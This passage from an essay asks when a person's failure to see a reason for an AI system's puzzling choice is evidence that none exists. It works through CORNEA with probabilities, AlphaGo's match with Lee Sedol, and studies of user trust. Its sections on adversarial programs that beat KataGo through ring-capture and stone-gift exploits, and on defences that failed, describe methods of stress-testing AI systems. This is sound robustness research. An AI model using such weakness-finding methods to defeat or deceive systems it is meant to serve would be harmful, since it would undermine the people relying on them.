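The reply has no counterpart in the debate about suffering. The God of that debate is perfect and all-knowing, so there is no domain in which God could be weak. A critic of sceptical theism therefore can't argue that God is more capable than people overall but no better than they are at deciding when to let a fawn suffer.

Critics must therefore find another way to argue that people would have noticed God's reason. Rowe argued that a loving God would not stay silent while people suffer, but would explain the reason or at least offer comfort. Sceptical theists reply that God's silence may also serve a good that nobody knows about. Both sides assume that God's judgement is superior, but they disagree about whether human beings should expect to see its results.

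The analogies that support sceptical theism also assume premise 2. Parents are better than their infant at practically everything. A chess grandmaster is better than the novice at chess, and the puzzling move is a chess move. If the grandmaster gave the novice baffling advice about a mortgage, the analogy would no longer help. People who compare an AI system to a grandmaster assume that the system's puzzling choice falls in an area where the system is strong.

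An AI system that was efficient without qualification, in Yudkowsky's sense, would resemble God in having no local weaknesses. But the definition can't show that any particular system meets it. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use, and search at least as wide a range of strategies as people could. Whether a hospital's system meets these requirements for rotas depends on facts about the system and about rotas. Its success in other domains is evidence that it does, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely its abilities in different domains are correlated.

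There are also tasks at which even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't be very good, according to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. A system with unlimited computing power and memory would still have to obey the laws of physics. No measurement is perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Today's weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when guessing from the local climate record does better. Better instruments and models could extend that limit somewhat, but not indefinitely.

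This shows that no amount of intelligence alone guarantees superiority in every domain. It supports the reply less than it may seem to, because a system can sometimes choose well without being able to predict what will happen. One reader pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where it stays controllable, instead of trying to predict its chaotic paths. Similarly, a system that can't predict which nurses will be ill next month might still draw up excellent rotas by leaving enough slack on every shift. Where a limit does hold, it applies to people too, so it gives nobody a reason to trust their own judgement over the system's.

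### The person must also be good at seeing reasons

The head nurse and the technician are looking at the same choice by the same system, so if the system is weak at rotas, it is equally weak in both cases. Yet her failure to see a reason for the choice is good evidence that there isn't one, while his is almost no evidence. A person can rely on their own failure to see a reason only if the system is weak in the domain and they are good at seeing reasons there.

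A local weakness is by definition a domain where the system is no better than the person judging it, but the two may be equally bad. Neither can predict the weather on a given day next year, for example. If a system recommends holding an outdoor wedding next year on 14 June rather than 15 June, and a guest sees no reason to prefer the 14th, the guest's ignorance isn't evidence for or against the recommendation.

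A system and a person may also be equally good at a task. Heninger and Johnson mention tic-tac-toe, which is so easy that people already play it almost perfectly, leaving a superintelligence no room to do better. In the strict sense, tic-tac-toe is then a local weakness, since the system is no better than an adult who knows the game. But that is no reason to think its moves are probably pointless. A local weakness removes the extra trust that came from the system's superiority. How often its choices are good still depends on how well it does the task, and two equally matched experts can both be right most of the time.

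A person can also be more skilled than the system and still miss its reasons, because it has information the person lacks. Perhaps two experienced nurses had asked for that night off in confidence, and the system had read their messages. The head nurse would have understood this reason at once, but she had no way of seeing it. Many AI systems work with large stores of records, so this gap can remain even when the person and the system are equally skilled. The easiest remedy is to ask the system for its reasons. They are much easier to see if it explains its choices honestly. If it can't explain them, or makes up explanations afterwards, the person has to work out the reasons without its help.

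Someone can also do a task well without recognising why another person did it differently. The head nurse may draw up excellent rotas by following habits that have worked for twenty years. If so, she may be slow to see the point of a rota built on a different principle, even one that an average planner could have thought of.

### The chance of a good reason after seeing none

Three probabilities show how much each condition matters. Let g be the chance that the choice has a good reason, as estimated before the person looks for one. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that the person sees no reason when there is one. Let s be the chance that the person sees no reason when there is none. Usually s is somewhat below 1, because people sometimes think they see a reason that isn't there.

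Suppose the system makes 1,000 choices of the same kind, and that g is 0.3, m is 0.1 and s is 0.9. Then 300 of the choices have good reasons, and the person misses the reason for 30 of them. The other 700 have no good reason, and the person sees none for 630 of them, having imagined one for the other 70. The person is therefore puzzled by 660 choices, of which 30 have good reasons, or about 5 percent. The general formula is:

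chance of a good reason after seeing none = gm / (gm + (1 − g)s)

The numerator is the chance that there is a reason and the person misses it. The denominator is the chance that the person sees no reason, whether or not there is one.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Seeing no reason multiplies the odds that there is a good reason, g to 1 − g, by m/s. This lowers the odds if and only if m is smaller than s, which is CORNEA in numerical form. If m and s are equal, the odds stay the same and the search provides no evidence either way.

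The probability m can be larger than s. Suppose the reasons for a system's good choices are often too intricate for the person to follow, and the person misses them 80 percent of the time. Its bad choices tend to resemble textbook solutions, so the person imagines a good reason for them half the time. Then m is 0.8 and s is 0.5, and seeing no reason is evidence that there is one. If the chance of a good reason was 50 percent beforehand, it rises to about 62 percent.

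In the theological debate, Rowe set the equivalent of s at exactly 1. If there is no God, then God permits nothing, so no known good justifies God in permitting anything. Any miss rate below 1 then makes the unexplained suffering at least slight evidence against God. With AI, a real system has always made a choice, and people can talk themselves into seeing wisdom in it, so s can be below 1.

The requirement that m be below s is weak, since a miss rate of 0.8 meets it when s is 0.9. Some versions of CORNEA are stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one that applies only to evidence strong enough to take someone from neutrality or disbelief to belief, and requires m to be below 0.5. This version suits the head nurse's question better, because she wants to know whether she can conclude that there is no reason, and slight evidence isn't enough for that conclusion.

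The change from Wykstra's original wording to probabilities answered an objection by the philosopher Justin McBrayer. Under the original wording, the test is whether a person's evidence would have been different if the belief were false. Suppose a nursery tells a parent that a child has slept at every nap time for three months, and the parent infers that the child is asleep at nap time today. The record would be the same if the child were awake today, so the original wording seems to rule out a sensible inference. In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend CORNEA by restating it in conditional probabilities. The test is then how likely the record is, given that the child is awake today. A child awake today is more likely to be an irregular sleeper, and irregular sleepers seldom have perfect records, so the evidence can pass.

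The difference matters for AI because much of the evidence about where a system is weak comes from past records. The results of last year's trial would be the same whether or not this week's rota is good, but they are still a reason to expect less of the rota.

### Four cases

The table gives four invented cases, all with s at 0.9, so the person imagines a reason for 10 percent of the choices that have none. A strong system has good reasons for 95 percent of its choices in the domain, and a weak system for 30 percent. A strong person misses 10 percent of the good reasons, and a weak person misses 80 percent.

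| System | Person | g | m | Chance of seeing no reason | Chance of a good reason after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.805 | 0.94 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

The presumption of unseen reasons is right when the system is strong and the person is weak, as when a novice watches a grandmaster. Most of the grandmaster's moves puzzle the novice, so being puzzled by a move lowers the chance that it has a good reason only from 0.95 to 0.94.

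When the system is weak and the person strong, the chance falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The head nurse would be in this position if the trial had shown that the system was very poor at making rotas. She could then reasonably conclude that it had no good reason for the night shift, even though it is far more capable than she is in most other ways.

When both are weak, the answer of 0.28 could mislead the technician. He sees no reason for the night shift, learns that there probably isn't one, and may think his judgement was sound. But the chance that there was a reason was already 0.3 before he looked. His failure to see one barely changed that figure, because a good rota would have puzzled him nearly as much. His grounds for doubting the choice come from the system's record.

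When the person and the system are both strong, the person is rarely puzzled by the system's choices and takes being puzzled seriously. Seeing no reason for a choice lowers the chance that there is a good one from 0.95 to 0.68. A good reason is still more likely than not, because the system so seldom chooses badly. A top grandmaster is in this position after studying a strong chess program's move for hours without finding its point. The miss rate of 0.1 easily passes even the stricter version of CORNEA, so failing to see a reason is good evidence that there is none, but a strong record can still outweigh that evidence.

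The value of 0.3 for a weak system is an extra assumption. Learning that a system is no better than the head nurse at rotas removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that most of its rotas are bad. If she starts instead from an even chance that the system has a good reason, and sees none, her miss rate of 0.1 brings that chance down to 0.10. For the technician, whose miss rate is 0.8, it is 0.47. With an even starting chance, the result depends almost entirely on how well the person can see reasons.

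Another commenter on the Arbital article suggested that when Google Maps seems to be sending you on a stupid route, there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that the route really is stupid and a 60 percent chance that there is a good reason for it, such as a traffic jam ahead. These figures are a guess, and by the formula no single figure can be right for every driver. A taxi driver who knows the streets and has just heard the traffic news will miss fewer of the good reasons for a route than a tourist will, and so should be more suspicious of one that seems stupid.

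### When the person does not know which case applies

The head nurse may not know whether the system is good at rotas. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the system is strong at rotas and its reasons are mostly beyond her, as in the table's first row. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is weak at rotas and she is good at seeing reasons, as in the second row.

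Imagine 1,000 choices divided in these proportions. Of these, 800 fall where the system is strong, and 760 of those have good reasons. She misses the reasons for 608 of the 760 and sees no reason for 36 of the 40 that have none, so 644 choices puzzle her. The other 200 fall where the system is weak, and 60 of those have good reasons. She misses the reasons for 6 of the 60 and sees no reason for 126 of the 140 that have none, so 132 choices puzzle her.

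Altogether she is puzzled by 776 choices, and 614 of them have good reasons. So when she sees no good reason for a choice, the chance that there is one is 614/776, or 0.79. It was 0.82 before she looked, so a one-in-five chance that she is a good judge of a weak system weakens the presumption very little.

Her puzzlement also makes it more likely that the system is strong. Of the 776 puzzling choices, 644 come from the group where it is strong, so the probability of that case rises from 0.80 to 0.83. She misses so many of the system's reasons where it is strong that about 80 percent of its choices there puzzle her, compared with only 66 percent where it is weak.

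With these numbers, the head nurse's failure to see a reason brings the chance of a good one below half only if she was at least 54 percent sure of the second case before she looked. Knowing in general that AI systems have uneven abilities is unlikely to make her that sure about rotas.

The result changes if she is good at seeing reasons whether the system is strong or weak. Suppose her miss rate is 0.1 in both cases, and the system still has an 80 percent chance of being strong and a 20 percent chance of being weak. Then only 112 of the strong system's 800 choices puzzle her, compared with 132 of the weak system's 200. Her puzzlement raises the chance that the system is weak from 0.20 to 0.54 and lowers the chance of a good reason from 0.82 to 0.34. So a baffling choice can be evidence of a local weakness, but only for someone who would have understood a strong system's choices.

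Repetition makes things worse for someone who would not have understood the system's reasons, because each puzzling choice should increase her trust in it. Suppose, with the original miss rates, that five choices in a row puzzle the head nurse. If the choices are independent of each other within each case, the chance that the system is strong at rotas rises to 0.92, and the chance that the latest choice has a good reason rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

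Sceptical theists have made a similar point about suffering. Some critics argue that each unexplained evil is slight evidence against God, so together they are strong evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Perrine and Wykstra reply that evidence of one type may rule out some versions of a hypothesis, after which more of it has no further effect. Sunrises and sunsets count against the theory that the earth goes round the sun with one side always facing it, but no number of them counts against the theory that the earth also spins. Similarly, unexplained evils may count against the existence of a God who always explains, but not against that of a God whose reasons are usually hidden.

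It is easier to believe that an agent could always have more hidden reasons when the agent is all-knowing. The conclusion about the hospital's system depends on the head nurse's initial estimate of 80 percent. If that estimate was too high, she can't correct it from her own puzzlement, but she could from evidence that doesn't depend on whether she can see the system's reasons, such as how often patients came to harm on the shifts it planned.

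## Go as a case where the unseen reason could be checked

The head nurse may wait months for figures on patient harm, and she will learn little from them about any one night shift. In the board game Go, people can check a puzzling choice much sooner. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The goal is clear, the game has a winner within hours, and anyone can later return to a position and study what else might have happened.

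In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Several times, professional players could not tell whether an odd move by the program was profound or a mistake.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. *How Google's AI Viewed the Move No Human Could Understand* (2016), a news report from the match, says one commentator called the move very strange and another said he had thought it was a mistake. Both were far better at Go than almost anyone watching. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the professional Michael Redmond took one of AlphaGo's moves in that game for a transmission error. Google later reported that, according to DeepMind's data, the chance of a human player choosing move 37 was 1 in 10,000.

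The point of move 37 became clearer the same day, when the blog post *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) connected it to two earlier unusual moves. At move 13, AlphaGo had played elsewhere when professionals would first have extended a position at the bottom. At move 15, it had made a probing move that players usually save for much later. Move 37 made these stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

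AlphaGo won the game, but players often win in spite of a bad move. One Korean commentator, quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made when he was short of time. Later analysis is better evidence about the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer Go program, and found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because both programs learned largely by playing against themselves and could share a misjudgement. But the position on the board, the result and the later analysis all support the move, and the commentators' first impression was almost certainly wrong.

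### Moves 78 to 87

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee played move 78 in the centre of the board, and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016) describes AlphaGo playing some baffling moves in this game. Commentators wondered whether these were errors or more of the unusual strategies that had often worked that week.

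Their hesitation was reasonable because AlphaGo had won three straight games. Some observers had begun to doubt professional criticism of it after its first win. In *Four More Games*, the blogger Kierulf considered a move in the first game that a professional had called "slack", and wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was just removing the remaining risks. This is the presumption of unseen reasons, and nothing in the early moves of the fourth game gave the commentators cause to abandon it.

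This time AlphaGo really had made a mistake, and it eventually resigned. According to NPR (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of the DeepMind team, first wrote that the program had "thought" it was doing well after the mistake, then clarified that he meant the output of its value network, which estimates the chance of winning. That estimate was about 70 percent at move 79, when AlphaGo made the mistake, so anyone who checked it then would have been reassured. It fell sharply only at move 87, after AlphaGo had made three more moves.

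Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could judge when to trust human opinions over its own. AlphaGo was not a superintelligence, but its failure shows why being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a system can tell when its own judgement is wrong. To detect that it had misjudged the position, the program would have had to use the same faulty judgement.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said after the game that because the program improves by playing against itself, it is hard to predict when and where it will have gaps in its knowledge. He added, in remarks published by beSUCCESS, that internal tests alone rarely reveal such weaknesses. Self-play would seldom have prepared AlphaGo for Lee's move, which, according to DeepMind's data, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto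 that it was difficult to work out which weakness had led to the loss.

Lee's own diagnosis, according to the broadcaster DW, was that AlphaGo had more trouble when playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. The next game couldn't test the first claim, because Lee asked to play Black, which gave AlphaGo White.

The experts also had to revise their view of Lee's move. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that Redmond had called move 78 "really brilliant" and said that it enabled Lee to win. By the next day, according to Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016), he had gone through the variations and become convinced that the move didn't work, though it had somehow provoked a fatal error from AlphaGo. KataGo's later analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) fits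 this revised view, since KataGo kept a comfortable lead in the continuation after move 78.

So winning the game had made Lee's move look sounder than it was. For people as well as programs, a win is good evidence of a player's overall strength but much weaker evidence that a particular move was good. Careful analysis of the alternatives settled the matter, and a top human player could do much of that analysis overnight.

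### The sacrifice in the fifth game

The fifth game was a harder case. After a fierce fight on the left side of the board, many live commentators had found a continuation that would put Lee in trouble. AlphaGo instead used move 58 to make an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones, which looked like another blunder.

In *Game 5*, a commentary published by DeepMind, Fan (2016) examined the program's data from that moment. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous year. He found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The dead stones also turned out to have some use. Move 60, which would have failed earlier, now worked because of what had happened on the left. By move 68, AlphaGo had built a powerful formation and its estimate had passed 70 percent. It won after 280 moves.

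Fan still thought the exchange was foolish for a human player looking for the best move, and said AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game quickly. But a player that aims only to win does not need to win by much, so giving up stones can be a good move if enough of an advantage remains. An observer who counts territory may miss this reason.

The steady estimate isn't enough to prove that this was such a move. In the fourth game AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high after a losing mistake, and its figure of about 70 percent at move 79 was badly wrong. A similar figure at move 68 of the fifth game seems to have been roughly right, so the number alone can't show whether an estimate is accurate. The rest of the fifth game supports the estimate better, since it rose to 84 percent by move 90 and 92 percent by move 144, and AlphaGo stayed ahead to the end.

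Even that evidence is imperfect, because Lee contributed to the result. Fan thinks Lee made a serious mistake at move 79 of this game, when he chose safety over a bolder move he would normally have preferred. Fan suspects that the unexpected gains from AlphaGo's sacrifice had made Lee overconfident. It's probably fairest to say that move 58 didn't lose the game but may not have been the best move available. A choice can have a good reason and still be worse than the alternative the observer had in mind.

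### When people can see a reason afterwards

People can often recognise a good reason that they would never have found. Fan writes that none of the professionals had imagined the jump AlphaGo made at move 40 of the fifth game, but that they all agreed it was right once it was on the board. He explains that the stone loosely connected White's groups on the left and right, limited Black's prospects at the top and began to enclose the centre.

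A professional might fail to find AlphaGo's move nearly every time and still understand it within minutes of seeing it. When someone is judging a choice the system has already made, the relevant miss rate is how often they fail to understand such a choice after seeing it. The commentators' trouble with move 37 also shows that understanding can take time, so a choice is more suspicious if its reason is still hidden after an hour of study than after ten seconds.

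Access to the program's calculations helps too. In September 2016 DeepMind released detailed commentaries on all five games and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that Fan worked on them with two of the strongest professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and that the commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments during play. These records sometimes corrected people's guesses about what the program was doing. Fan reports that nearly every published commentary on the fifth game assumed AlphaGo would answer a certain Black move with a double hane, bending around the opponent's stones twice in a row. The data showed that its calculated reply was an extension, followed by a different sequence.

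Professionals also took up ideas from AlphaGo's play. DeepMind (2017) quotes Zhou as saying that players now felt freer and that everyone was trying styles nobody had tried before. This is weaker evidence than Fan's explanations, because people can copy a successful move without understanding why it succeeds. Still, it suggests that people could understand at least some of the program's reasons. Players had missed them because they had learned from one another to reject certain moves early.

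### A program that loses to weak players' opponents

AlphaGo's error at move 79 happened once, and it took one of the best players alive to provoke it. KataGo handled that position well but had a weakness that opponents could exploit much more reliably. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

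Their most successful adversary doesn't play Go well. A team member who was a novice beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Yet the adversary beat KataGo in almost every game at settings where KataGo is much stronger than any human. The table shows the adversary's results as KataGo examined more positions before each move. Each "visit" is one step in that search.

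| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent. But KataGo still lost most of the games with ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search made the weakness harder to exploit but didn't remove it.

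In the games it loses, KataGo builds a large ring-shaped group of stones, does not detect that the group is in danger, and loses all of it to the adversary. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate had at least fallen several moves after its mistake, with much of the game still to play.

An earlier adversary had exploited a different failure, in which KataGo without search passed too soon and ended the game while it was behind on points. The researchers easily fixed this by stopping KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They found the ring failure when they attacked the repaired version, and the same attack also worked against the original.

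People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without help from a computer. He beat a top-ranked program based on KataGo in 14 of 15 games. In the remaining game he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since repeated the result against several Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

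These results show that when one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first can still lose to the third. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices, yet a novice beat the adversary. A single rating can't describe all these players, just as an overall score can't describe a system with uneven abilities.

They also show how small a domain may need to be. Even Go, a single game with few rules, is more than one domain for KataGo, because its success in ordinary positions is poor evidence of how it will do when it has a ring of stones to defend. An amateur can easily learn to recognise and protect these rings, and will then judge such positions better than KataGo, which would still beat them soundly in any ordinary game.

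### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with threatened rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this and two other defences would hold against new attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025).

None of the defences succeeded. A new adversary beat a May 2024 version of KataGo, which had practised much more against such attacks, in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. For the second defence, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The resulting program lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had practised against, but the final adversary still beat it in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

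The third defence used a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network gives most weight to nearby stones, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard for it to assess. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board more directly. It lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary that exploited the same general weakness. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training programs on games against themselves, but they haven't shown this.

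The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096. But the successful adversaries mostly used new versions of the same ring. To a person, the versions look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The program apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common.

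Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness that may be the clearest example of a puzzling choice with no good reason behind it. KataGo repeatedly gives its opponent two stones. Normally it could then take one stone back, but here a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. Giving up the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. KataGo had also trained with the rule, and it receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

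The adversary that exploits this weakness won 91 percent of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched further.

An observer who had just watched the fifth game between AlphaGo and Lee would find KataGo's gift hard to interpret, because in both cases a program far stronger than any human gives up stones for no visible benefit. AlphaGo's lost stones left it with useful threats elsewhere, and it stayed level or ahead, while KataGo's gift leads to a loss that a competent player can follow move by move. The observer can tell the two apart by tracing what happens next, but not by the program's strength or how strange the move looks.

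### When to presume that an engine's odd move is clever

Yudkowsky used chess programs as one example of efficiency, but allowed that a top grandmaster might still find a better move than the program's. Arbital goes much further in advising ordinary players that a modern chess program won't make any mistake they can understand as one.

KataGo shows that this advice can fail for a superhuman Go program. An amateur who knows about the rings can predict a serious error before KataGo makes it and explain afterwards why it was an error. By Yudkowsky's definition, KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to that amateur in those positions. In Go, at least, a program can make errors that a beginner could learn to spot and still beat every human in normal play, although a commenter defending the idea of efficiency had suggested that an AI without it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

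The amateur has to know about the rings to recognize the weakness. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before their work. KataGo already had them in 2021, but a player who thought one of its moves was foolish then had no way to tell a real weakness from their own ignorance.

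That history also shows how rarely the failures arise in ordinary play. The adversary won 97.3 percent of its games while steering every one towards the same weakness. That figure doesn't measure how many of KataGo's moves were bad, since one or two errors among a hundred or more can lose a game. When nobody is trying to produce such a position, an engine's strange move is still usually a good one, so an amateur reviewing a normal game should go on assuming that the engine saw something the amateur missed.

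The results may not carry over to other kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, and neither study attacked a chess engine. But there is also reason to expect other systems to be less dependable. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a dependable system should be easier to build there, since the programs are far better than people, the legal moves are few, and every opponent is looking for weaknesses.

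How much an observer should trust a strange move by KataGo depends on the position. In an ordinary opening, the move deserves the benefit of the doubt. But if KataGo has a large ring of stones that is being surrounded and it plays elsewhere, a player who knows the weakness should check whether the ring can escape capture before looking for a deeper plan.

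## Whether people can tell where a system is weak

Amateurs learned about KataGo's trouble with rings from researchers who had trained other programs to find its weaknesses. The head nurse has nobody to do that for her, so she has to work out for herself whether her system is weak at rotas. If she can't, knowing that AI abilities are uneven won't help her much when one of its choices puzzles her.

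### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence is an early study of AI at work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers measured each consultant's ability, then randomly assigned them to have no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

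The researchers wrote two kinds of assignment, both similar to the consultants' daily work. One was about inventing a product and bringing it to market, and involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a difficult brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises its results. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher. On the brand case, consultants without AI gave the right answer 84.5 percent of the time. The rate was 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also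 had the introduction to prompts.

The brand case was clearly within the consultants' abilities. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. Of those who would have been right on their own, GPT-4 must have misled at least 16 percent, and at least 29 percent of those who had the introductory training. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 also corrected some people's mistakes. Its answer was as well written as its good answers, so it gave no sign of the mistake. It's also worrying that the group with the training did worst, perhaps because the training made them more confident in the tool.

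The experiment is limited evidence of whether people can recognise a weakness. It included only one task of the kind GPT-4 did badly, so it can't show how often people meet such tasks. The results also don't show what the consultants believed about GPT-4. Some may have doubted its answer and used it anyway to save time. Most of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right.

Whether a task is a local weakness also depends on the consultant, because the system is more likely to match or outperform someone who is less able at the task. On the product assignment, consultants in the lower half of the ability range improved by 31 percent and those in the upper half by 11 percent.

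### How one answer changes what people expect

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online respondents how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed the respondents how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 test tasks that ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

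When the researchers paired questions at random, the answer to one usually didn't change what people expected on the other. The changes that did occur followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's expectations. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it scored the first higher about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

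BERT's predictions suggest which subjects people think go together. A wrong answer in chemistry probably changes what they expect on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what they expect on arithmetic. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that an answer would change people's expectations was 46 percent for wrong answers and 32 percent for right ones.

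These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail badly with a language model. Vafa and colleagues give three examples from Llama-2 70B, released in 2023. It solved a problem about household saving but got a sum with single-digit numbers wrong. It correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions but failed on an almost identical question. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but not one about whether it was worse to stab someone or to take away a child's games. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

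A more capable model can therefore give worse results when people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly trusts the first model with arithmetic alone, but trusts the second with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gives 100 right answers, and the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. Because the second model gives more right answers, the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as is often the case in medicine or engineering.

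Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this problem, using BERT's predictions in place of people's actual expectations. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched those expectations. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when a user needs only better-than-even odds before relying on a model, but the worst, 0.379, when the user needs to be 99 percent sure. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

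That conclusion rests on very small differences. The best score at the 99 percent level was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca, and each score came from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions. At that level, the score is roughly people's average doubt about answers that turned out to be wrong. So on the questions each model failed, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of success and Alpaca about 61 percent. The more important result may be that this figure was above 60 percent for all eight models, which means that, on average, people would have expected each model to succeed on the questions it got wrong.

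These models are all old now, and people may have become better at predicting AI through using it. In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues still thought it was hard to predict what models fail at and why. They had tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and none could reliably build the chess-practice app in their example from a single request. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces move, but would at least have checked that the app let someone practise endgames. The example shows why the failure is surprising, but it doesn't measure how well users predict such failures.

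### What a user learns from each trial

Gans's economic model helps explain why even a careful user struggles to tell where a system is weak. In the model, the system makes its largest errors in the gaps between the tasks it knows, because the right answers to two tasks can differ more the further apart the tasks are. The user can't see where those gaps are and knows only how well the system does on average.

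Suppose the system's average squared error is 2, and the user would do better without the system on any task where the error is above 4. In Gans's model, the benefit of using the system for a task is:

benefit = 1 − (error ÷ largest acceptable error)

The average benefit is then 1 − 2/4, or half of what a perfect system would provide. A user who has to decide once, for all tasks, is better off using the system. But by Gans's formulas the error is above 4 on about 12 percent of tasks, and the user can't tell from the average whether the next task is one of them. The published average error may also be lower than 2, since a test that gives equal weight to short and long gaps would give an average of 1.

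Knowing the error on each task in advance would be very valuable. Suppose the average error is 2, and 2 is also the largest acceptable error. Using the system for everything then brings no overall benefit, because the bad results cancel out the good ones. Someone who could use it only where the error was below 2 would get about a third of the benefit of a perfect system.

In practice, users have to find out where the system is good by checking its answers. Each check gives them a rough measure of how well the system did on one task, and they adjust their expectations for other tasks according to how similar those tasks seem. For example, suppose a user expects an error of 4 on every task, then checks one and measures an error of 2. If the user trusts the measurement as much as the earlier expectation, the new estimate for that task is 3. The estimate moves 80 percent as far, to 3.2, for a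 task the user considers 80 percent similar, and stays at 4 for one that seems unrelated.

Experience with a system can make users more certain without making them more accurate if they are wrong about which tasks are similar. Someone who thinks that all questions about football positions are alike will become more confident about all of them with each right answer, even if the system fails on half. Gans calculates how fast users become sure of their picture of the system, and he notes that the beliefs behind that picture may be wrong.

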